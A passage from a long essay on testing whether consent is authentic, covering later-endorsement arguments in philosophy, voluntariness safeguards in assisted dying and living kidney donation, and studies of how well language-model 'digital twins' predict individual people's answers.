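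Brainwashing can pass the later-endorsement test, and the better it works, the more reliably it passes. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), the philosopher Elizabeth Harman imagines a drug that makes people choose things that seriously harm them, but keeps them happy with those choices and glad they took the drug. Nobody who knew this in advance would treat their future gladness as a reason to take it.

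Howard thinks Rawls dismisses later approval too quickly. All our values have causes, and parents shape their children's values deliberately. Howard thinks the patient's approval may carry some weight if it rests on values she now sincerely holds and can defend independently. But this condition is hard to check, because people can defend answers that someone else planted, as the Swedish voters did.

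Pettigrew, in the Blog of the APA, considers how a preference develops, using the example of Holt, who has never wanted children but has one under pressure from a partner and an unjust society. Looking after the child changes Holt's mind, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem a way to bond. Pettigrew thinks that preferences formed like this can support consent, because Holt was paying attention to parenthood itself and had room to reach their own view. If Holt later agrees to a second child, that consent is fully effective, but it doesn't excuse the pressure to have the first.

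If Ruth discovers over two years that she likes not having to follow fund prices, her approval comes from experience of the arrangement. Her approval would be much weaker evidence of authentic consent if it came from monthly messages in which the adviser congratulated her on her good sense. If the statements the firm writes for her compare her funds only with worse ones, she may approve because the comparison misled her.

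### Reasonable gladness can mislead too

Later approval can be a poor guide even when it is reasonable and well informed. Harman first considers choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should work. A fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way that she should conceive a child now because she will love it and be glad she had it. Harman thinks the girl's reasoning is bad, even though her prediction is correct and there will be nothing wrong with her love for the child.

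Both arguments seem to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, it states:

A person should prefer *p* now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it later, and that she will be no worse placed then than she is now to know or evaluate things.

A similar principle for beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same. But reasonable preferences can change, since they depend partly on whom we love. Once the child exists, its mother can admit that waiting would have been better for her and still not wish she had waited. At fourteen she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason to prefer conceiving now.

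Harman concludes that later gladness is usually a good reason to think a choice is right, but that other facts can defeat that reason. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person. People may also be glad because they can't identify with who they would otherwise have become. After five years of delegating, for example, Ruth might see checking funds as a nervous habit, feel no connection with the careful woman who used to do it, and be glad she signed.

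The philosopher L. A. Paul raises a related problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She argues that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they couldn't have imagined and also change what they care about. People therefore can't rationally choose such an experience by picturing how it would feel. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), Harman denies that parenthood is so hard to imagine. She argues that even if it is, a woman can rely on what other people say about its value. She also discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses because they are glad their own children exist and may treat that as evidence about whether to have children.

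### Asking about both futures

Howard argues that a tester should ask how the person would look back on each of the two options if she had taken it, and that the basic mistake is to ask about only one. She might or might not endorse each option in hindsight, so there are four possible combinations.

| | If she doesn't agree, she is glad she didn't | If she doesn't agree, she regrets it |
|---|---|---|
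| If she agrees, she is glad she did | Glad either way: supports neither | Supports agreeing from both sides |
| If she agrees, she regrets it | Supports refusing from both sides | Regret either way: supports neither |

The fourteen-year-old would be glad either way, because if she waits she will love a later child instead. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist, 2007) describes a philosopher who is choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden, and who would come to prefer whichever life they chose. It also describes someone who would regret either marrying or staying single. If they married, they would find that the marriage fell short of their ideals, but if they stayed single, they would have less exacting standards and wish they had married.

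When a person would later approve of either choice, the strength of her approval doesn't settle which is better. Harman gives the example of Mary, who is barely managing with four children. A fifth would make her whole family considerably worse off, but she would love the child so much that she would be gladder to have had it than to have prudently stopped at four.

How an attitude arose can sometimes help show whether it justifies the act that led to it. Howard discusses a story about an old French clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown would presumably have been glad of unbroken legs too. But the injury drastically limited what else he could do, and people often come to prefer whatever options they have left, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. Howard argues that the son's future gladness couldn't justify breaking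 his legs, because the father couldn't have distinguished such a preference from mere acceptance of a bad situation.

This reasoning is controversial when applied to disability. Harman thinks that parents should choose a cochlear implant for a deaf baby, even though a deaf adult can reasonably be glad to have grown up without one. Howard doubts that being deaf is worse than hearing and thinks it reasonable to deny that the adult's gladness is adaptive. But they agree that this gladness alone doesn't settle what parents should do.

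The top right cell is the only one where both sides favour agreeing, and Howard accepts that combination as a justification, other things being equal. Harman is less sure, because perhaps some kind of reasonable aversion could lead people to regret a better outcome, just as love can make it reasonable to be glad of a worse one. She leaves open whether such aversions exist.

Bykvist gives another reason for caution. In the grid below, a positive number means that a person likes a life, a negative number means that she dislikes it, and zero means that she is indifferent to it.

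| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While leading life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While leading life 2 | 8 | 6 |

She prefers life 1 whichever life she leads, so choosing it belongs in the top right cell. But she is indifferent to life 1 while leading it, and she likes life 2 while leading it. Bykvist holds that a life's value for someone depends on how they feel about it while living it, so on his view only life 2 is good for her. Agreement can therefore pass the test whichever life the person leads without being good for them. This doesn't refute the test as a test of consent, because people can authentically choose a life they will enjoy less.

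A persuader can also make consent pass the test whichever choice the person makes. Suppose the adviser will send Ruth statements praising her decision if she signs, and write to her every month about the gains she has missed if she refuses. She would be glad if she signed and sorry if she didn't, but the firm would have produced both attitudes. The table is informative only if the persuader doesn't control how she would feel after either choice.

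### Giving earlier selves a say

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of how much a person's past, present and future selves value each option. The later self's values then count towards the decision but don't necessarily settle it.

Suppose that before the conversation Ruth values keeping control of her money at 10 and delegating at 4. A later Ruth who had delegated would value that at 9, and one who had kept control would value that at 8. If the later self has weight *w* and the earlier self has the rest, then:

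delegating: 4(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 4 + 5*w*

keeping control: 10(1 − *w*) + 8*w* = 10 − 2*w*

Delegating is better only if *w* is more than 6/7, or about 0.86. But suppose the adviser's letters about missed gains would reduce the later Ruth's satisfaction with keeping control from 8 to 2. Keeping control is then worth 10 − 8*w*, and delegating is better if *w* is more than 6/13, or about 0.46. Counting the earlier self makes it harder, but not impossible, to manufacture a pass. It also requires us to measure different selves' values on a common scale and decide how much each self should count.

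### Binding a later self

Some people with recurring mental illness arrange for their earlier decisions to override their later ones. Someone with bipolar disorder might write a self-binding directive while well, saying that doctors should admit her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts spending wildly, even if she refuses at the time. These directives are also called Ulysses contracts, after the hero who told his sailors to tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Dutch law provides for them.

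When the time comes, her earlier consent conflicts with her present refusal, and the doctors can't wait to find out what she will think afterwards. One reason to follow the directive is that she foresaw this refusal and decided, in better health, that it shouldn't count. But she is refusing now, perhaps because she has sincerely changed her mind. If her illness has taken away her capacity to decide, the directive seems a better guide to her values than her refusal. If she still has that capacity, following the directive would take away her right to the last word, which Enoch calls sovereignty.

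A patient's advance directive can be better evidence than a psychiatrist's prediction that she will be grateful for treatment. If she has had several episodes, she may have gone through one with treatment and another without it, and looked back on both. But her family or hospital could have pressured her into writing the directive, so it needs testing too.

Ruth's adviser might offer her an authorisation she couldn't cancel for five years, to stop her from panicking in a market crash. She might have good reason to want that. But she would be binding herself on the advice of a firm that profits from it, and if she later regretted it, she couldn't act on that regret.

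### Before there is anything to look back on

When Ruth signs, she hasn't yet formed her later view of the decision. "You'll thank me later" is a forecast from the party that wants her signature. Asking a language model to play an older Ruth would only produce another forecast. Better evidence might come from how she felt after a similar decision, such as handing her tax return to an accountant.

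The experience of earlier customers could also help. A fair survey would include people who turned the adviser down and people who signed and then cancelled, since those who are still customers are probably the most satisfied. Surveys of regret among living organ donors also have to account for the people they don't reach. But even if 70 of 100 similar customers were glad they had signed, the survey couldn't establish whether Ruth would be glad too.

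Widespread regret among customers would be more informative than widespread approval. The firm has good reason to keep customers pleased with their decision, so many would probably approve whether the arrangement suited them or the adviser was just good at managing their feelings. If many regretted signing despite the firm's efforts, and markets hadn't just fallen, Ruth would have a strong reason to wait.

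## How voluntariness is judged in assisted dying and living organ donation

Unlike Ruth's decision about her savings, an assisted death or a kidney donation can't be reversed. In assisted dying, the only people who can look back on the decision are those who didn't go through with it, so later endorsement can't reveal when a decision was wrongly judged voluntary. Legislators and hospitals have therefore had to judge beforehand whether a decision is voluntary, meaning free from controlling pressure from other people or from a lack of acceptable alternatives.

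Every place that allows assisted dying requires a voluntary request, according to *Assisted death in eating disorders* (Roff and Cook-Cottone, 2024). Roff and Cook-Cottone consider a request voluntary when the person acts deliberately, from authentic desires, with enough understanding and free from controlling influences. Only the last condition is about pressure, and it is the hardest for a doctor to observe because most pressure happens at home.

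### What four laws require

In assisted dying, either the patient takes a lethal drug or a doctor or nurse gives it. The Dutch law of 2002 allows both and leaves much to the doctor's judgment. *Patient perspectives on advance euthanasia directives in Huntington's disease* (Ekkel, Depla and colleagues, 2022) lists the law's criteria. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, agree with the patient that there is no reasonable alternative, and consult an independent doctor who sees the patient.

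Canada has had two tracks for assisted dying since 2021. Track 1 is for people whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable, and Track 2 is for people who might otherwise live for decades. Healthy Debate's *Doing right by the law, and doing right by our patients* (2025) describes the worry that poverty and prejudice against old or disabled people would push some of them towards death. Legislators responded by adding safeguards to Track 2, including a minimum 90-day assessment period and consultation with an expert in the patient's condition.

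Oregon's law, in force since 1997, covers only people with less than six months to live and relies more on formal steps. The 2017 Act in the Australian state of Victoria also relies more on formal steps. *Too much safety?* explains that patients there make at least three formal requests and the state health department must approve each case.

| | Netherlands | Canada | Oregon | Victoria (2017 Act) |
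|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for the request | Voluntary and well considered | Voluntary, and not the result of external pressure | Voluntary | Voluntary, without coercion, and enduring |
| Requests | No fixed number | One in writing, usually confirmed just before death | Two spoken, one written | Three |
| Minimum wait | None | None on Track 1, 90 days on Track 2 | 15 days, unless the patient would die sooner | Usually nine days |
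| Assessors | Treating doctor and an independent doctor | Two independent doctors or nurse practitioners | Two doctors | Two senior doctors |

These standards resemble different tests. The Canadian wording is close to a but-for test, because it concerns what caused the request. If a woman's son keeps mentioning the cost of her care, but she would have asked to die anyway, her request could meet this standard. The Dutch phrase "well considered" is closer to a reflection test, while Victoria's "enduring" adds a requirement that the request last over time.

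A private interview is the obvious way to find out about family pressure, but none of the four laws makes one a main safeguard. Doctors and researchers have recommended private interviews instead. *How can we improve the experiences of patients and families*, a Canadian study, advises assessors to hold part of the assessment without relatives and to explain why. A hypothetical case in *Implementing voluntary assisted dying in New South Wales correctional settings* includes a confidential interview with a prisoner who asks to die.

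A second assessor helps most if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each would miss 30 of 100 pressured patients. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only nine, but if the second always follows the first, both will miss the same 30. *Descriptions and Experiences with Medical Assistance in Dying Models Across Canada* reports that the meaning of "independent" varies across the country. Some places forbid contact between the assessors, so the second doesn't know what the first concluded. Even then, both may miss the pressure if the patient hides it well.

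### What assessors do

Pesut, Thorne and colleagues (2026), in *Assessors' decision-making regarding applicant eligibility for Track 2 medical assistance in dying*, interviewed 14 doctors and nine nurse practitioners in four Canadian provinces. The assessors shared an understanding of voluntariness, capacity and the purpose of the 90-day assessment period, but differed over when a natural death is "reasonably foreseeable" and what counts as a reasonable means of relieving suffering.

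In UBC's *Canada’s Track 2 MAiD system presents challenges for assessors*, Pesut describes the assessment as a series of conversations about who the patient is and why they are asking for an assisted death now. Assessors also review past treatment and the patient's support at home. The process often takes longer than 90 days, partly because records are incomplete and some specialists refuse to take part. Assessors valued discussing difficult cases with colleagues. These discussions probably improve their thinking but make their judgments less independent.

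Assessors also worried about what would happen to people they turned down. Someone whose authentic request is refused may face years of suffering they had good reason to want to end, so refusing every doubtful case isn't a safe policy either.

The interviews show how assessors think about voluntariness, but not whether two assessors would agree about the same person. Roff and Cook-Cottone report that clinicians often disagree about whether psychiatric patients who ask to die have capacity, and that nobody has validated a capacity test for assisted dying. Pressure is probably harder to judge than capacity, because an assessor can examine the patient's understanding directly but has to infer what relatives say at home.

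Clare Fellingham, an anaesthetist who assesses patients for assisted dying in Western Australia, describes how she judges whether a request is voluntary in Centre Think Tank's *Dr Clare Fellingham interview*. Her first meeting with a patient lasts at least an hour and a half. She prefers to hold it at the patient's home, with whichever relatives the patient wants there. If the family worries her, she asks them to leave. She then asks the patient how they first heard of assisted dying, whom they have discussed it with, and what would happen to their relationship with the family if they changed their mind. She may also talk to the family separately, compare the two accounts and call the patient's regular doctor. If she still isn't convinced that the request is voluntary, she finds the patient ineligible.

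Her question about changing one's mind avoids much of the difficulty of a but-for test, because the patient only has to predict how people they know well would react to a refusal, not imagine a life without the family's influence. A patient who would never say "my son is pressing me" might say that the son would be furious or would stop visiting. The question would have been useful in Ruth's case too. If somebody had asked her in the fiftieth minute what the adviser would do if she said no, she could have answered from experience that it would bring up her daughter again.

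In nearly four years, Fellingham has suspected only one family of influencing a patient's request, and she says it was blatantly obvious. She concludes that coercion is extremely rare, but she may have missed subtler cases if the only one she noticed was blatant. Her stronger argument is that her patients are already close to death, so relatives have little to gain by hurrying it, and in her experience families more often push patients to stay alive. That reasoning doesn't apply to Canada's Track 2, where patients aren't close to death and dying may spare a family decades of care.

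She also calls capacity and freedom from coercion "two sides of the same coin". They are better treated as separate questions, because someone with excellent capacity can understand a threat and still give in to it.

### Patients whose assessments went wrong

The psychiatrist Madelyn Hicks (2006) collected several troubling cases in *Physician-assisted suicide*, a review critical of legalisation. In one, a Dutchman called Cees asked for euthanasia a month after learning that he had motor neurone disease. Two doctors assessed him, as the law required. Neither ever asked to see him alone, and both let his apparently resentful wife answer their questions, although he could still speak understandably and type. He kept postponing the date. When a doctor asked whether he was sure, he wept, and his wife answered yes for him.

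Cees had a second assessor and plenty of time, but he lacked the safeguard of a private interview. In another Dutch case, a wife who no longer wanted to look after her sick husband told him to choose between euthanasia and a nursing home. He was terrified of the home and chose euthanasia. His doctor knew why he had chosen it and went ahead, so a better test of consent would have made no difference.

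Requiring two approvals protects patients less if a family can keep looking until it finds them. In Oregon, a psychiatrist thought that the family of an 85-year-old woman with cancer and worsening dementia was pressing her to die. A psychologist then approved the request, and she received the drug. Fellingham's patients may also look for another practitioner if she turns them down. This protects people from one assessor's mistake or prejudice, but it also gives a pressured patient another chance to be approved.

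We can't estimate how often coercion happens from a few stories that a critic selected. Hicks acknowledges that nobody had studied this, though she notes that supporters of assisted dying had themselves offered two of the cases to journalists, including Cees's. Twenty years later, Braun, Henking and colleagues (2026), in *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz* (a German review of voluntariness in requests for assisted suicide), still found hardly any data and had to draw on research into psychiatry, childbirth and organ donation.

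Some patients ask to die to find out whether anyone still cares about them. Hicks retells the case of Mr C., a 72-year-old with severe lung disease who asked his doctor to put him out of his misery and said that it would save everyone trouble. The doctor refused and promised to keep trying to help. Mr C. took his hand and said, "Thank God. I thought everyone had given up on me." Nobody had threatened or deceived Mr C., so an assessor who checked only for threats might have classed his request as voluntary without discovering what he wanted.

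### Whether a lasting wish is an authentic one

Courts have treated stability as a sign that a wish to die is a person's own. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that the decision must have a certain permanence and inner firmness. Zürcher (2022), in *Free will and the desire for suicide in mental illness*, quotes a Swiss court that also required a lasting decision.

Many people who consider assisted dying later stop wanting it. For *Attitudes and Desires Related to Euthanasia and Physician-Assisted Suicide Among Terminally Ill Patients and Their Caregivers* (2000), Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues interviewed 988 terminally ill Americans, about one in ten of whom had seriously considered it for themselves. When the researchers interviewed the survivors again some months later, half of those who had considered it had changed their minds. Almost as many others had begun to consider it,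 so the overall share changed much less than individual views did.

Dutch people who write their wishes down seem much less likely to change their minds. Ekkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of people with an advance euthanasia directive, a document stating when they would want euthanasia. In the months before they died, 87% still wanted euthanasia. This is compatible with the American result, since writing a directive takes more commitment than seriously considering the idea. But only 47% of the Dutch group eventually asked for euthanasia, so the study doesn't show that doctors could safely have acted on the directives.

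People don't always update an advance directive for assisted dying when their views change. Ekkel and colleagues interviewed nine people with Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disease, for up to three years. None changed their directive or their plans for one. One man had said that he would end his life when he could no longer wash himself, because he didn't want home care. By his sixth interview, carers were coming three times a week and he liked it. He told the interviewer that he had "completely turned around", but didn't mention changing the document. Under Dutch guidance, a doctor may treat such a directive as the patient's request once the patient can no longer express one.

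He was the only one of the nine known to have reached a limit he had set himself, so we can't infer how often this happens. He may have sincerely dreaded being washed by strangers and then found that it wasn't so bad, so his change of mind doesn't show that his earlier view was inauthentic. Another patient feared the opposite kind of change and thought she should regularly see people sicker than herself, to remind her of what she didn't want.

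A wish can also last because the pressure lasts. Cees would have gone home to the same wife after a 90-day wait.

Zürcher holds that a desire to die deserves respect if it expresses what the person fundamentally cares about. On this view, how long the desire has lasted is only indirect evidence of its depth, since some shallow concerns last as well as deep ones. He also argues that a person's autonomy doesn't depend on where their motives came from, even if a mental illness caused them. This is a plausible reason not to dismiss a psychiatric patient's considered wishes. But a person, unlike an illness, can try to get someone to agree to something. If a relative spent years convincing a patient that she was worthless, her desire to die might eventually fit everything else she cared about, and we would still need to know where it came from.

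Waiting can also cause genuine requests to fail. In *Practitioners' experiences with 2021 amendments to Canada's medical assistance in dying law*, one practitioner recalls patients who qualified for an assisted death but couldn't have one because they lost capacity before they could confirm their request. Canada now lets some patients waive the final confirmation in advance. This prevents such refusals, but clinicians lose the last chance to hear a capable patient say no.

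### When there is nothing else to choose

A request can be free of pressure from relatives and still come from a lack of options. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti defines a choice as non-voluntary if the person makes it because they have no acceptable alternative. Ben Colburn, who later wrote *Autonomy, voluntariness and assisted dying* (2019), proposed in a 2008 debate with her that voluntariness depends on whether the person believes they have no acceptable alternative.

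Suppose a man asks to die because he thinks he must otherwise move into a nursing home, but his council would pay for care at home. He has an acceptable alternative but mistakenly believes he doesn't, so his choice isn't voluntary on Colburn's version. An assessor can correct this by telling him about the funding. If there were no funding, information would not help, and somebody would have to provide the care.

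The word "because" matters in both versions, since a woman may have no acceptable alternative and still choose voluntarily if she would have made the same choice anyway for reasons of her own. An assessor therefore has to learn why she is asking as well as what else is available.

As a condition for assisted dying, this definition would exclude many of the people the laws were written for. A patient in the last weeks of a painful cancer may ask to die because every alternative is unacceptable. Refusing her on those grounds would be cruel, since nobody can offer her anything better. The definition is more useful for identifying alternatives that somebody could supply. Braun and colleagues mention criticism of Canadian cases in which people asked the authorities for aids such as a wheelchair ramp and were told about assisted dying. Such a person needs the ramp before anyone can learn much from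 a request to die.

Canada's Track 2 rules partly address this by requiring assessors to consider ways to relieve the patient's suffering, but Pesut and colleagues found that assessors varied in how they did this. The Dutch require that there be no reasonable alternative, yet Roff and Cook-Cottone cite a review in which 27% of patients with personality disorders who received euthanasia had never had psychotherapy. Some may have refused it, as patients are allowed to, but assessors still seem to interpret "no reasonable alternative" quite loosely.

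A lack of alternatives makes consent manufactured only if the party seeking agreement took them away. The wife who offered only euthanasia or a nursing home did something like this. In a less clear example from Braun and colleagues, a niece says during a conversation about assisted suicide that she can no longer pay for her aunt's care. On the usual philosophical definition this is probably not a threat, because the aunt may have no right to the money. The remark could still determine the aunt's decision, whether or not the niece meant it to. An assessor therefore has to look for relatives' remarks that changed what the patient thought she could choose, even if none was a threat.

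### The dispute in England and Wales

Parliament has argued over these safeguards for two years and twice failed to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales. The House of Commons passed a bill in June 2025, but it ran out of time in the House of Lords on 24 April 2026, as Blackburn (2026) reports in *UK House of Lords accused of 'obstructionism' as time runs out*. Supporters accused a few peers of prolonging the debate to block the bill. According to CMS's *End of the road?*, opponents replied that the bill's flaws and the risks to vulnerable people justified the many amendments.

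A new, almost identical bill would have let adults with less than six months to live apply for an assisted death, subject to approval by two doctors and an expert panel. MPs rejected it by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026. Opponents cited possible coercion of vulnerable people and a lack of safeguards for disabled people, according to the Associated Press's *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying in England* (2026). The Royal College of Psychiatrists thought the bill left too many questions unanswered about protecting people with mental illness. Lauren Edwards, the bill's sponsor, called the existing law too cruel and unjust to stand.

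In Hansard's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Debate* (2025), Baroness Hayter, a supporter of the bill, points out that nobody now checks for coercion when people travel to Dignitas, the Swiss organisation that assists suicides. A British panel might protect those travellers better than no panel, even if it missed some pressured patients.

Opponents can accept this and still vote against the bill, because legalisation would make assisted dying available to many people who would never have gone to Switzerland. If even a small share of them were under pressure that the panel missed, the total number of manufactured requests could rise. The outcome depends on how many people are pressured and how many of those cases assessors detect, and neither side has these figures.

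### Assessing people who give a kidney

Living donors take a smaller risk than patients who ask to die, but the operation does them no physical good. They usually give the kidney to someone they love, and that relationship is also the most likely source of pressure.

In Britain, an independent assessor trained by the Human Tissue Authority must interview every living organ donor. Armitage (2025), in *An Even Fairer Exchange*, says the assessor checks that the donor has capacity, is under no duress and expects no reward. Assessors see the donor and recipient both separately and together. The medical and psychological assessment generally takes months, and donors can withdraw at any time. Armitage describes this rigour partly to support his case for paying donors, and gives no figure for how often assessors miss pressure.

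Since 2007, American federal rules have required hospitals that take organs from living donors to provide an independent donor advocate, who must not routinely work on transplants. The advocate protects the donor's interests, even when the recipient is desperate for a kidney. Unlike a rival adviser, the advocate doesn't have to argue against donating.

Many transplant teams have also offered a private medical excuse. A donor who wants to withdraw tells the team in confidence, and the team tells the family only that the donor is unsuitable. Fellingham's question is a way to find out what consequences a patient would face for refusing. The excuse reduces those consequences, so a donor who knows about it and still goes ahead is less likely to be acting out of fear of the family's anger.

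But the excuse doesn't remove the donor's own guilt, and donors can use it only if someone tells them about it early and in private. It also misleads the recipient. A vague statement that the donor isn't suitable is better than an invented illness, which could frighten relatives who think they might have inherited it.

Even with such protections, 40% of the American donors whom Maryam Valapour and her colleagues surveyed for *Assessing Elements of Informed Consent Among Living Donors* (2011) reported feeling some pressure. A woman may feel that she must save her brother even when nobody has said a word to her, so this figure isn't an estimate of manufactured consent. Her choice may not even be voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, since she gives the kidney because she can't accept the alternative of watching him die, though few decisions could reflect her values more clearly.

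### Why donors decide at once and rarely regret it

In the late 1960s, the psychiatrists Carl Fellner and John Marshall interviewed people who had donated a kidney or were preparing to. They reported in *Kidney Donors: The Myth of Informed Consent* (1970) that these donors had typically decided as soon as they heard, often by telephone, that a relative needed a kidney. The doctors' careful later explanations made little difference. Fellner and Marshall concluded that the decisions didn't meet the American Medical Association's requirements for informed consent.

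Donors who agree immediately fail a deliberation test, which requires people to have weighed the relevant information before they decided. They may still pass the reflection test, which depends only on what they would say if they did weigh it. A woman who agrees before her sister has finished asking might still agree after studying the surgeon's statistics for a year, because her commitment to her sister is decades old and no plausible level of risk would outweigh it.

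An immediate yes is more worrying when nothing from before the request explains it. Ruth took an hour to decide and learned a great deal in that time, but if she had never wanted to delegate before that evening, her decision may be less her own than the sister's immediate one.

However, the donor's first answer can't rule out pressure. A brother may agree as quickly as a willing donor would because his mother is crying on the phone. The months of assessment should give him time to reconsider, but they also give the family time to celebrate his decision, which may make it harder to back out each week. The wait is therefore a better test if the donor can withdraw at any point with an excuse that keeps his real reason private.

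Most donors who answer surveys endorse their decision later, as most patients do after involuntary psychiatric admission. For *Long-Term Follow-Up of Living Kidney Donors* (1999), Elizabeth Johnson and her colleagues at the University of Minnesota sent a questionnaire to 979 people who had donated a kidney there. About 60% replied, and 4% of those regretted donating. The rate among all 979 could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the others regretted it, to about 42%, if all of them did. It is probably much nearer 2%, but unhappy donors may be less willing to fill in a hospital's questionnaire.

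A donor's later approval is better evidence than the gladness of Harman's fourteen-year-old mother, because the donor already loved the recipient when she decided, so the reason she gives afterwards was available to her from the start. This explains how she can stand by a decision she made without deliberating. Neither the risks she hadn't studied nor the months that followed changed what mattered to her.

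Her approval may also depend on the outcome. Johnson and colleagues found that donors were more likely to say they wouldn't donate again if the recipient had died within a year. Donors also have a reason to accept a loss they can't reverse, and relatives who pressured them may have praised them since. To apply Howard's grid, we would also need to know how people who considered donating but withdrew feel about it, and surveys of donors leave them out.

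The table matches each safeguard with the test it most resembles. Nobody has measured how often any of them gives a false pass or a false fail, so the last column gives the nearest evidence.

| Safeguard | Test it approximates | What is known about its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated requests and a waiting period | Reflection test | Half of terminally ill Americans considering assisted dying had changed their minds some months later. Lasting pressure can survive the wait, and some patients lose capacity during it. |
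| Second assessor | None of its own: repeats the first assessor's test | Clinicians often disagree about capacity in psychiatric patients. No comparable figures exist for pressure. |
| Private interview, with a question about changing one's mind | But-for test | One clinician suspected a family once in nearly four years. Nobody knows how many cases such interviews miss. |
| Expert consultation and discussion of alternatives | Rival adviser, limited to missing facts and options | Canadian assessors differ over which alternatives are reasonable. |
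| Advance euthanasia directive | Agreement by an earlier self | 87% of authors still wanted euthanasia near death, but only 47% asked for it. |
| Independent donor assessor or advocate | But-for test, run by someone with no stake in the answer | 40% of surveyed American donors felt some pressure, which need not mean that their consent was manufactured. |
| Private medical excuse | But-for test, with the family's reaction largely removed | Unknown. It can't help donors who never hear of it. |
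| Follow-up survey of donors | Later endorsement | 4% of those who replied in Minnesota regretted donating, and about 40% didn't reply. |

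## Simulating a person to learn what they would have agreed to

Most tests of consent depend on what a person would have done in conditions that never occurred. A court can't repeat a patient's consultation with a proper warning, and nobody can repeat Ruth's evening with an adviser who never mentions her daughter. But a tester could build a digital twin of Ruth, which is a language model given data about one person and instructed to answer as that person would. The tester could then present the offer to the twin in every frame, with and without the pressure, and before and after a rival's reply. The results would reveal something about Ruth only if the twin's answers closely matched hers.

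### Building and scoring a twin

The usual method is to put a person's data into the model's prompt. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then gave a model the interview, the survey answers or both, and asked it questions whose answers they had held back. They also tried fine-tuning the model, or training it further, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers.

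Building a twin doesn't require a special interview. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from a long-running German household survey, which they chose because it resembles the records that firms accumulate about their customers.

People don't always give the same answer twice, so researchers often divide a twin's score by the person's own consistency. An earlier version of Park and colleagues' study reported 0.83 for twins built from interviews, 0.86 when survey answers were added, and 0.74 for twins given only demographic facts such as age and sex. In the revised version, participants repeated 79.5% of their answers when asked the same questions two weeks later. The last column of the table divides each score by that figure.

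| What the prediction used | Answers matching the person's | Divided by 79.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| Interview and survey, with fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.95 |

A score of 0.92 is less impressive than it seems, because a rule that ignores the person entirely scores 0.75. The interviews and surveys still raised the share of matching answers by more than 12 percentage points over demographic facts alone.

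The interviews and surveys did not improve predictions of decisions about money. The participants also played games with real stakes, including one in which they chose how much to entrust to another player. The average error was 0.27 for twins given only demographic facts and 0.29 for those given interviews and surveys. Ruth's decision was about whom to trust with her savings, so this result may be more relevant to her than the survey scores.

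### The individual or the average

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins, which were models given a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. They ran 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article, and scored how close each twin's answers were to the person's. For example, answering 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only demographic facts, 0.734 for models given no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers.

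The full data did help the twins rank people, but only weakly. Across participants, the average correlation between a twin's answer and the person's was 0.20, compared with 0.15 for demographic facts alone. Kinzinger and Hartmann's best correlation was much higher, at 0.59, probably because their held-back questions came from the same survey as the twins' data, whereas Peng and colleagues used entirely new studies.

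Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain how a twin can score well while revealing little about the person. They divide each answer into four parts:

answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's reaction to this question + noise

Suppose people's average willingness to delegate their pension is 40 out of 100. Ruth tends to answer everything five points higher than most people, but her rule about keeping an eye on her money lowers this answer by 30. Without noise, her answer is 15. A model given only the average would predict 40, and one also given her general tendency would predict 45, which is even further from her answer.

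Ahn and colleagues used a dataset in which people answered the same questions twice. They estimated that 54.8% of the variation around the average answers came from people's stable reactions to particular questions, 6.4% from general tendencies, and the rest from noise. The twins recovered about a tenth of the variation in those stable reactions, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. In all four datasets, predicting the average answer for everybody was more accurate than using the twins. In one, the average's accuracy was 92.6% of people's consistency in their own answers, compared with 89.0% for the twins.

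In Ahn and colleagues' comparison of two models, fine-tuning made both worse at capturing these individual reactions. This doesn't contradict Park and colleagues, whose fine-tuned model was trained on other people's answers to the same questions it was tested on. Ahn and colleagues also tested mostly older models without long interviews, so better twins are possible. But their twins were far more accurate on questions about support for policies than on most others, which suggests that a twin's accuracy on one subject is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

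People with unusual traits may be the hardest to simulate. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked them to complete a personality questionnaire as each person. In one version, GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.5 on a five-point scale, but it was 0.2 for the most open quarter of people and 1.1 for the least open. The sample was small and the models were old, but the pattern is worrying for consent. A digital twin might portray someone like Enoch's Christian Scientist, whom the prudent-patient standard already serves badly, as more typical.

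### Predicting who would have answered differently

A twin that predicts held-back answers very well may still fail at counterfactuals. Suppose ten of 100 customers sign under an adviser's pressure but would refuse without it, while the other 90 would decide the same either way. Their twins predict those 90 perfectly, but also predict that the ten would sign in both conditions. The twins get 190 of the 200 answers right, an accuracy of 95%, yet all ten customers whose agreement the pressure produced are false passes.

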